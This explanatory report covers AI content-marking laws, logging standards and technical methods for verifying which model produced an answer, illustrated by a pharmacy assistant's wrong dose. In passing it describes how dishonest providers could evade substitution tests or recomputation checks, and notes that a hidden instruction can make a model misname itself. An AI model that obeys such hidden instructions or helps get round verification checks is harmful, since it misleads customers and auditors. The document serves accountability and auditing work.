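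Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires the outputs of generative AI systems to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The requirement covers audio, images, video and text, and has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July, gave systems already on the market by that date until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

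The duty falls on the provider of the AI system, which under the Act includes a company that puts a system into service under its own name. A pharmacy that builds an assistant around another company's model may therefore have to mark the answers. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 let such a company rely on a watermark from the model's developer, but the company is still responsible for showing that it complies. The pharmacy would therefore need to know whether its supplier's watermark is on by default. For text from OpenAI's API, it is off by default.

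A mark can satisfy Article 50(2) by indicating only that AI made the content. The guidelines describe the mark's purpose as helping people distinguish AI content from other content and verify its origin. They don't require providers to keep a full provenance chain, meaning a history of where the content came from and how it changed.

The guidelines exclude source code, single words, image captions, messages that only machines read, and the intermediate reasoning of AI agents from the marking requirement. They also exempt standard editing, including grammar correction and translation. The law therefore requires a mark if Claude summarises a pharmacist's German leaflet, but not if Claude translates it into English, although the translation will probably carry Claude's watermark anyway.

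These guidelines don't bind the courts, but Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use them as their main reference when they assess compliance.

### What the code of practice adds

Article 50(2) doesn't name a technology. The details are in the June 2026 *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing it is voluntary. The European Commission has judged the code adequate, so companies that sign can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. Other companies have to convince the authorities that their own methods are good enough. By 18 November 2026, the provider section had 103 signatories, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.

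The code separates measures that signatories must take from those it merely encourages or allows.

| Measure | Status in the code |
|---|---|
| Metadata stating that AI generated or changed the content | Required if the file format supports metadata |
| Digital signature and time-stamp on that metadata | Required, with a time-stamp if the system has the time available |
| Hidden watermark | Required, except in text under 200 tokens |
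| Names of the AI system and its provider, and time of generation | Encouraged |
| Type of edit, such as removing an object | Encouraged |
| Model identifier and version number | Allowed |
| Logging or fingerprinting of outputs | Allowed |
| Compute and safety-filter status | No measure |

The code requires two layers of marking because neither is sufficient alone. It doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed metadata. The pharmacy's AI-generated picture of a shop would therefore carry both a content credential and a watermark, but the credential could comply without identifying the model.

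The code's requirements for text depend on whether it is "containerised", such as the contents of a PDF or Word document, or free-form, such as text in a chat window or on a website. A long report in a PDF needs both metadata and a watermark, while a long chat answer needs only the watermark because free-form text can't carry metadata.

The pharmacy's 62-token answer doesn't need a watermark or signed metadata. It still counts as AI-generated text under Article 50(2), since the guidelines' exception for short outputs covers only things like single words and captions, but it is below the code's 200-token threshold for a watermark. If the app exported the same answer as a PDF, the file would need signed metadata.

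Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires at least a notice telling customers that they are talking to an AI system rather than a person, but the notice doesn't have to name the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a hidden mark isn't enough because customers can't see it. One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough, but riskier uses, which the guidelines say include health advice, will probably need reminders.

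In the code, "logging" means only storing a word-for-word copy of each output so that a detector can later search for a match, as Dathathri and colleagues described. Bontcheva and colleagues limit these logs to outputs and require signatories to let users control what is stored and for how long. They also state that the measure creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A company could therefore comply fully with this part of the code without recording the prompt, model version or filters behind an answer.

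### Free detectors and the February 2027 deadline

Signatories must offer a way to detect every mark they use. The detector must generally be free. If it is expensive to run, a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. The public must have access to the detector for any content it may see. The main exception is for watermarks in free-form text, where companies may limit access to verified experts because the results are less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their text detectors.

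Two less prominent requirements would help investigators. If a mark contains extra information, the detector must include it in the result, so a company that puts the model version in its credentials can't leave it out of the detector's results. The detector must also let users download a signed copy of the result that contains a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. Months later, a journalist could use this copy to show which file the detector had examined, even if the company had since changed its detector.

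A company that replaces a detector must make sure the new one can read older marks. If it shuts down a detector it developed itself and offers no replacement, it must hand that detector to the authorities. Without these rules, the marks on old content could become unreadable.

At present, a journalist who finds an image with no credential may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to reduce this work. They can adopt a common method for sending a query to the right detector, put a public "signpost" in the content that identifies it, build a shared detector, or find an equally effective solution. Any of these could lead the journalist to the right company faster, though none requires the company to say more about how it made the image.

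### California's list of fields

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also known as SB 942, is more specific. It has applied since 2 August 2026 to companies whose publicly available generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. These companies must include a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must contain four items, or link to a permanent web page that does:

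- the name of the provider
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date at which the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a per-request record. The Act requires the version number, which is optional in the EU's code. But it doesn't apply the requirement to text, even though its definition of generative AI includes systems that write text. The pharmacy's answer about the dose therefore doesn't need any of the four items, though its picture could need all of them.

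The version number may also be less precise than an investigator would like. The Act refers to the version of the "GenAI system", which could be an app or an image generator, so this field has the same weakness as C2PA's software agent field.

The unique identifier is useful only if it can be matched to a record, but the Act doesn't require the company to keep a log under that identifier. It also forbids the company's free detector from revealing unique information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. If the identifier were a request number linked to a customer's account, the detector might have to hide it. A random number for each file would be easier to disclose, and the company could keep the link to its own records private.

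The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 30-day violation would cost a company $150,000, which is little for a large AI company and far below the EU's maximum. The Act puts more pressure on companies that license an AI system from someone else. If a provider learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

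A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extends the law to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, they must check content for provenance data in widely adopted formats, tell users whether such data exists, name any AI system involved, and let users inspect the details. They may not knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible. Many of the platforms that stripped the credential in The Washington Post's test will have to change how they process uploads.

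Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must offer a similar disclosure on devices first produced for sale in California from 2028 on. The disclosure includes the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time.

### China's and India's rules

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label must include the content's attributes (such as that AI generated it), the service provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

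Online platforms have to read this metadata and add a visible notice if it identifies a file as AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the file, the notice says it may be AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but the platform finds traces of AI, the notice says the platform suspects the file is AI-generated. In all three cases, the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, so an investigator with the file could see which service made it and which platform distributed it.

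The hidden label does not have to include the time or the model version. It is part of a file, so an answer the pharmacy's customer reads in a chat window would have only the visible notice.

The measures require a provider to keep logs only when it supplies content without a visible label at a user's request, for instance to a pharmacy that wants a clean picture for its leaflet. The provider may do this if its service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must then keep the "relevant logs" for at least six months. The measures don't list what these logs must contain. The logs presumably need to show who received the unlabelled content, but that doesn't require a record of the model version or filters.

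India's rules for online intermediaries, amended in February 2026, cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video. Services that create such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier that points to the service. India, like California, leaves out plain text, but it doesn't require the version number that California does.

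### Logs for high-risk systems

A mark helps someone who has the content but doesn't know where it came from. Logs are more useful to the pharmacy's customer, who already knows the source, because what matters in that case is how the system produced the answer.

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for specified uses in areas such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An assistant that answers general questions for a pharmacy's customers is probably not high-risk, but it could be if it gave individual treatment advice and qualified as medical device software.

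Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after release, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

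For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't mention model version, compute or filters. A company could still find it hard to comply without recording version changes. If a recruitment tool started rejecting more women after an update, a log that left out the update would be little help in identifying the risk. The case for recording compute is weaker, since it may have no bearing on the risk. The case for recording filter status is somewhere in between and depends on what the filter does.

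Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must be longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects an applicant on 15 January, who learns in September that it may have discriminated against her. A company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted hers in mid-July, and would have to argue that six months was appropriate for a hiring tool.

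None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the specified uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lewis Silkin notes that the amendments did not change the obligations for high-risk systems and that companies will need considerable time to prepare.

### Standards for what goes in a log

Even when the law requires a log, engineers have to decide which events to record and what to call them. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging that was in draft in 2025, is meant to help them decide. It describes common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information, and companies are supposed to use it alongside a risk management system. European standards bodies took up the draft in their work supporting the AI Act.

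OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names that developers can use for the data their software records about its own operation. These include a set for generative AI, which was still in development in late 2025. The pharmacy's app could use these names to log its request.

| OpenTelemetry field | Value for the pharmacy's request | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.provider.name | Example AI | Provenance |
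| gen_ai.response.id | The response's identifier | Provenance |
| gen_ai.request.model | examplechat-latest | Model version |
| gen_ai.response.model | examplechat-2026-11-20 | Model version |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | 1,840 | Compute |
| gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | 62 | Compute |
| gen_ai.response.finish_reasons | stop | Safety-filter status, in part |

Separate fields for the model the app requested and the model that answered solve part of the alias problem. A pharmacy with two providers could also search both sets of logs with the same field names. But the app can record only what each provider sends back. If Microsoft's API returns a name that the customer chose, as in Zairi's example, the app records that name in the response field and the snapshot remains unknown.

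The finish reason is a weak record of filtering because "stop" means only that the answer ended normally, whether or not a filter checked it. The value "content_filter" does show that a filter stopped the answer.

The standards body HL7 has a more detailed proposal for health records. It publishes FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging medical data in which each test result, care plan or patient is a separate "resource". HL7's draft *AI Transparency on FHIR*, which it put to a ballot, adds ways to mark resources that AI has influenced. The simplest is a tag, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which software can attach to a whole resource or to a single element, such as one diagnosis in a longer report.

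In one of HL7's examples, an AI system reads a PDF with the results of an HbA1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar. The system creates a patient resource and an observation resource, and both get the tag. A doctor who opens the record later can see that software copied the number, and might check it against the PDF before changing a prescription. The tag doesn't show whether a clinician has already reviewed the number.

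A fuller record, called a Provenance resource, can answer that question. It can name the person who verified the result and link to a description of the AI system, including its manufacturer, model number and version. It can also include the prompt and the documents the system received. If a pharmacist saved the assistant's answer in the customer's medical record, this format could preserve both the model version and the retrieved leaflet, which is often what an investigator needs most. According to the draft, the most detailed level of recording is very verbose and may not be worth the trouble after a model's early use. The draft has no specific field for compute or safety filters.

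### How a hash chain exposes a changed log

Even when a log follows a standard format, an employee of the provider might change the recorded model version after a customer complains. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log that makes such changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it.

The software links each entry to the previous one with a hash, which it calculates from the new entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value instead. In Ojewale and colleagues' software, this value is the word "GENESIS", and the hashes are calculated with SHA-256, the procedure that C2PA also uses.

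A much simpler procedure can show how the chain works. Suppose a number represents the contents of each entry, and the software calculates:

new hash = last two digits of (7 × previous hash + contents)

With a starting value of 1, three entries from the pharmacy's request might look like this:

| Entry | Contents | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app's question arrives | 12 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 19 |
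| The 20 November snapshot answers | 35 | 7 × 19 + 35 = 168 | 68 |
| The output filter takes no action | 8 | 7 × 68 + 8 = 484 | 84 |

The employee now changes the second entry to name an older snapshot, which changes its contents from 35 to 36. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets a hash of 69 for that entry, but the log still contains 68. If the employee corrects that hash to 69, the third hash should be 91, but the log still contains 84. Every later hash would have to change too, which on a busy service could mean millions of entries by the end of the day.

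However, a computer can easily recalculate millions of hashes, so someone with full control of the log could rewrite everything from the altered entry onwards and produce a consistent chain. Cutting entries off the end also leaves a consistent chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that repeating the calculation can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this claim is too strong when one company controls the chain.

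The company can make changes to its log detectable by regularly giving the latest hash to someone else. If an auditor had received 84 on Tuesday evening and the log ended in 91 on Wednesday, the auditor could detect the change without ever having seen the entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest registering hashes with an external time-stamping or transparency service, and having each organisation sign its own entries. These measures can't reveal an entry that was false from the start or, as with Kamimura's log, an event that was never recorded.

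Ojewale and colleagues also propose using the same fields for every entry: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment, further details, the two hashes, and an optional signature. Entries can record individual requests and responses, as well as decisions such as who approved a new model. For requests, their software records the response time and stores hashes of the question and answer, which reveal less than the full text.

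Their example is a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators want to know which model and instructions were in use and who had approved them. The log has an entry for each change, so they can find the last one made before the customer's conversation. A company that kept such a log wouldn't need to attach the version to every answer if everyone got the same version at the same time. But if the bank was testing a new model on a tenth of its customers, or a router was choosing among several models, the investigators would need the version used for that request.

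The proposed entry types cover a filter that acts but not one that runs and finds nothing. If the pharmacy's answer had no filter entry, a reader couldn't tell whether the filter had found nothing or never run, just as they couldn't from an empty field in an API response.

A hash chain could also help the pharmacy and its provider compare records without exchanging their full logs. The provider could give the pharmacy a signed reference to its entry for req-7f3a91, along with the model version and a hash of the answer. The pharmacy could check the hash against the answer in its own log, and an auditor could later ask the provider for the entry behind the reference. Ojewale and colleagues have built only a small open-source demonstration, so it isn't clear yet how well this would work for companies that handle millions of requests a day.

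### Which facts the rules cover

The table compares the laws and formats by the four kinds of fact in a per-request record. The first five rows are laws, and the last three are voluntary formats. In those three rows, "field" means only that the format has a place for the fact.

| Law or format | What it applies to | Provenance | Model version | Compute | Safety-filter status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
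| EU marking rule and code | Audio, images, video and text | AI origin required; provider and time encouraged | Optional | No | No |
| EU high-risk logs, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems | Relevant events; detailed list only for biometric identification | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| California | Images, video and audio | Provider, time and identifier required | Required for the system | No | No |
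| China | Files with text, images, audio or video | AI origin, provider and reference number required | No | No | No |
| India | Realistic audio, images and video | Identifier for the service required where feasible | No | No | No |
| OpenTelemetry | Any request a company logs | Fields | Fields for requested and actual model | Token counts | Partly, through the finish reason |
| HL7 draft | Health records | Tag and detailed fields | Field | No | No |
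| Ojewale and colleagues | Any AI system's log | Fields | Field | Response time only | Entry when a filter acts |

None of these laws requires a provider to disclose how much computation an output used, what a safety filter did to it, or, for text answers, which model version produced it. The EU's code requires a watermark in long chat answers, but the watermark doesn't have to include the model version.

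Suppose the pharmacy's assistant belonged to a large provider in California and read the wrong dose aloud in a synthetic voice. The audio would need a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and an identifier, although the same words shown as text would not. Even in the audio, the version number might identify the system that produced the voice rather than the model that got the dose wrong.

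## How can an outsider check that the metadata is true?

Providers fill in these fields themselves, even when a law requires them. A signature lets an outsider detect later changes to the provider's statement, but, as with C2PA credentials, it doesn't show that the statement is true. If the pharmacy's record lists the snapshot of 20 November, an outsider needs separate evidence that this snapshot produced the answer.

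### Three ways a record can be wrong

The provider may be mistaken about what it ran. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying AI outputs, mentions a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The metadata for such an answer could name the right model without showing the fault.

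A provider may also substitute a model without updating the record. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a busy service that sends requests to a less heavily used version of the model. In the worst case, the provider deliberately names an expensive model, runs a cheap one and keeps the savings.

Outside tests can't separate these last two cases, because the difference is what the provider knew. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of unofficial resellers, therefore uses the term "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the advertised model and the evidence, without inferring intent.

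### Comparing an API with a reference model

The pharmacy can't see inside the provider's servers, but it can send questions and study the answers, which is called a black-box test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early one. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. Software then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and calculates:

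difference = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Suppose two reference answers share 10 tokens on average, and so do two API answers. If a reference answer and an API answer also share 10 on average, the difference between the sets is 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0. If they share only 7, the difference is 10 + 10 − 2 × 7 = 6. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

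In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of change to a model, including quantisation, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different model's would have.

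A provider can evade this test by cheating less often. When Cai and colleagues took only 20% of the answers from a quantised model, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Asking a model to identify itself was unreliable, because models usually gave their family name correctly but not their size, and a hidden instruction could make them name a different model.

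### Newer tests

*API-TAIL* (2026) improves on these results for open models. An auditor who has the weights measures how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it. A legitimate choice, such as a different temperature, shifts all the answers together, so the auditor first corrects for any shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

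When a substitute model wrote 10% of 200 answers, API-TAIL detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a 10% substitution in the settings where both were compared. API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. But in one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which the pharmacy would want to detect behind a current name. There, API-TAIL never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution in only 7% of audits.

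Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main models, but auditors can still compare a reseller with the official API. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask each service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models favour different options, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents. A hidden change to the system prompt can also alter the pattern, and the test can't identify the cause. *KBF* (2026), which fingerprints models by the limits of their knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the service ran the model it claimed.

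Some resellers appear to substitute models. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 papers, and tested three of them closely. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they checked failed a fingerprint test. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. If a pharmacy used one of these resellers, every record could name "Gemini 2.5 Flash" even though its assistant performed much worse than that model. These findings don't extend to official providers or to resellers that disclose where they send requests.

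A comparison with the official API can't show whether the official provider is honest. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker check that also works on the official API. It uses prompts for which the model gives two possible next tokens almost the same probability. A slight change to the model can change which token is more likely, so an auditor who keeps sending these prompts can notice that the model has changed. With this method, the pharmacy could have learned that "examplechat-latest" had changed since October, but not which snapshot it now pointed to.

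### Why these tests rarely settle a single case

Black-box tests use many answers to assess a service, so they provide limited evidence about any single answer. If an audit showed that a provider sends about 10% of its requests to a cheaper model, the pharmacy would have good reason to complain. But without other evidence, the chance that the cheaper model wrote its customer's answer would be only about 10%. An audit that found no substitution on Friday also wouldn't show which model answered on Tuesday. The answer's text is little help, because either model could plausibly have written those 62 tokens.

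### Recomputing an answer

A verifier with the model's weights can check a particular answer by repeating the calculation on trusted hardware. This is faster than generating the answer, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel.

The two calculations may differ slightly even if the provider is honest. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 gives 101. AI chips add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and the workload. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

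Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, allow for this by comparing the model's internal values. Every 32 tokens, the provider's software saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The verifier recomputes these values and accepts the answer if the two sets are close enough. In the paper's experiments, the method caught every change of model and every altered system prompt, including a short instruction to praise tacos. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports a detection rate of 82.59% for TOPLOC, so TOPLOC's perfect score probably depends on the kinds of cheating tested.

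A provider could also get past TOPLOC by generating an answer with a small model and then running the finished text through the large one to get the right internal values. The check would show that the large model had processed the text, but not which model had generated it.

DiFR closes this loophole by fixing the randomness. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same seed, they add the same random numbers. The pharmacy's answer might have reached this point:

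| Next word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| twice | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| four | 2.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

The provider's software picks "four", and the verifier's software should pick it too. If the provider's answer contained "twice" instead, the gap would be 0.4. Rounding can explain a few tiny gaps but not many large ones. In this invented case, the recomputation would also help explain the wrong dose, because the model favoured "twice" but the random draw selected "four".

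In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. About 300 tokens were enough to detect heavy quantisation, but subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. Even when the metadata is true, a 62-token answer would contain about one mismatch, so this method works better on batches of answers. A second version of DiFR, which compares internal values as TOPLOC does, detected heavy quantisation from two tokens, so it could check a single answer for a large change.

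### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation produces evidence at the time of the request. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that is meant to protect software even from the machine's owner. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

1. The hardware calculates a hash of the software when it loads.
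2. The software handles the request and calculates a hash of the input and output.
3. The hardware signs a document that contains both hashes, using a key that the provider cannot extract.
4. The customer checks the signature, compares the first hash with that of the published software, and compares the second with the question and answer.

To confirm the model as well, the attestation has to cover the model's weights. Cai and colleagues point out that this method moves trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer.

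Attestation is efficient enough for ordinary use. With Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip, Cai and colleagues found that it reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report losses of 1–3% on a newer chip when engineers configure it well, and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so independent measurements would be useful. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) includes a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The slowdown could be greater for a model spread across many chips, because the chips must encrypt the data they exchange.

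### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret information it depends on. As *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains, the provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that a model with the declared design and the committed weights produced that answer from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a hardware manufacturer.

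The main obstacle has been the computing time needed to produce a proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B. At one pass per token, proving the pharmacy's 62-token answer would take about 14 hours. Checking a proof is much faster. *TensorCommitments* includes a comparison in which it took about four seconds.

*Sable* (2026) can prove that a model's output is correct to the last bit. Its proofs reveal parts of the calculation and the weights, so it is not yet zero-knowledge. A company that used it for a closed model would eventually reveal the whole model. For now, it suits an auditor or customer who wants to check a model with public weights.

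The table compares the three methods. The last column gives the largest model used with each method in the tests described here, though the methods may be able to handle larger ones.

| Method | What it shows | What an outsider must trust | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | The answer fits the named model and settings | The verifier and its copy of the weights | One extra pass for each answer checked | Llama 3.1 70B |
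| Attestation | Particular software turned this input into this output | The hardware manufacturer and the published hashes | 1–3% of throughput at best | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this output | The mathematics and the link between the commitment and the model's name | 803 seconds per pass | Llama 2 13B |

### Public logs of approved software

An attested hash is useful only if the customer knows which hash to expect. A dishonest provider could give different customers different lists of approved software. A public append-only log gives everyone the same list, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. Unlike the hash-chained logs of individual requests, this log records software releases.

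Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a customer's own device. According to Apple's post *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes a hash of all the code that runs on these servers and releases the software for inspection within 90 days. Before sending a request, a device checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request only for servers whose software is in the log. If the hardware protections hold, Apple can't secretly run special software for one customer, because that software would have to appear in the log.

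Private Cloud Compute limits what someone investigating a wrong answer can learn. Apple publishes the compiled programs but only part of their source code, which makes them harder to inspect. The servers also delete the user's data after responding and keep no log of it. If the system had given the wrong dose, an investigator could find out which software was allowed to run on Tuesday but could not get the question and answer from Apple.

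### Which method can check each fact

| Fact | Best available check | What may remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and time | Signature and independent time-stamp | Whether the provider passed the request to another company |
| Model version | Recomputation, attestation or zero-knowledge proof | Whether the weights belong to the named snapshot |
| Compute | Attestation or proof of the token count; statistical tests of effort | Chip time and energy |
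| Safety-filter status | Attestation of each filter | Whether another filter acted elsewhere |

Checks on compute are the least direct. The pharmacy can count the tokens in a visible answer, but checking the number of hidden reasoning tokens requires the special audits described earlier. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes tying each bill to a proof or attestation of the run. An auditor could then match every accepted request to one receipt and recalculate the price. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a test of reasoning effort that needs no reference model.

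### Why "no filter acted" is harder to prove

Recomputation, attestation or a proof can link an answer to the model that ran, because that claim concerns a single computation. Proving that no filter acted is harder because the claim covers everything that happened between the question and the reply. The provider would need to show a complete list of filters and rule out any other route between the two. Otherwise, it could truthfully attest that one filter took no action while a second filter, outside the secure hardware, cut a sentence from the answer.

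Recomputation can rule out some of these possibilities. If rerunning the model with the recorded input and seed reproduces the pharmacy's whole answer, an output filter probably did not rewrite it. The same check could expose the hidden changes that Anthropic once planned for Fable 5, if the verifier had the original prompt and weights. But a filter that lets an answer through leaves the text unchanged, so recomputation can't distinguish "ran and passed" from "not run".

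*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) raises the question of whether a third party could later establish that a declared safeguard had run and which policy it had applied. Jin and colleagues' method can establish the first by running an open-source filter inside secure hardware, which signs evidence (an attestation) that the filter ran before the response went out. In tests, they detected every simulated change to the filter's code, the attestation or the response. Response times rose by 34% on average, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one without secure hardware.

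Jin and colleagues warn that this does not prove safety. One filter they used caught only 54% of unsafe content in their tests. Because its code is public, a dishonest developer can also look for ways around it. *KNOX* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents. Its secure hardware can sign a record that software checked an action against every applicable rule. If another AI model makes the judgement, the record shows that model's input and decision, but only testing can show how often its decisions are right.

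### Why closed models need an auditor

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and repeat its calculations. For a closed model, only the provider can do this unless it gives someone else access.

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can keep the weights secret, but outsiders still need help to interpret the result. A customer could verify that weights with the same hash answered on Tuesday and Friday, but could not tell whether that hash belonged to examplechat-2026-11-20 or to a cheaper model under the same name. An auditor would have to examine the weights and vouch that the hash belongs to the named model. For example, an evaluator that tested the snapshot before release could record its hash, and customers could look for that hash in later attestations.

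*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check one answer from a closed model. The provider saves the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers. The customer picks a block and has secure hardware recompute it. Checking only some blocks saves work, but a fault in an unchecked block could go unnoticed.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) relies on an auditor who poses as an ordinary customer. The provider publishes a hash of its model and, with each answer, sends a commitment to the scores behind the model's choices. The auditor waits until the answers arrive before asking for proof that the hashed model produced them. The provider can't then substitute another model's scores, because it has already committed to the original ones.

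The auditor needs to check only a small share of requests. If a provider secretly substituted a model in 1% of requests and a check always detected a substitution, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But to check the pharmacy's own answer, the auditor would need the saved data for req-7f3a91. IMMACULATE lets the provider delete this data after a set period if nobody has requested an audit, so a customer who complained too late could not have the answer checked.

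## Does request-level metadata help investigate incidents?

Request-level metadata helps explain an incident only if one of its fields relates to the cause. An auditor could confirm every field in the pharmacy's record and still not know why the assistant gave the wrong dose. Since 2025, AI companies have published detailed accounts of several failures, and investigators can use these to examine which fields would have been useful.

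### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for finding the causes of incidents, meaning events in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. The framework borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the crew's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's management. It sorts causes into three groups.

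- System factors are the developer's choices, such as the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools).
- Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page that contains malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose a poor course of action or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term to classify visible behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

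The pharmacy's wrong answer could involve all three. The app might have retrieved the leaflet for a different strength of tablet, the system prompt might not have told the model to check the strength, and the model might have overlooked the strength printed on the leaflet. Each fault would need a different fix.

Ezell and colleagues then match the causes to the information that could reveal them.

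| Information | Examples | Causes it helps identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, retrieved text, reasoning, answers, filter results, times and identifiers | All three groups |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, model version, settings, access to the model itself | Mainly system factors, though version and settings help with all three |
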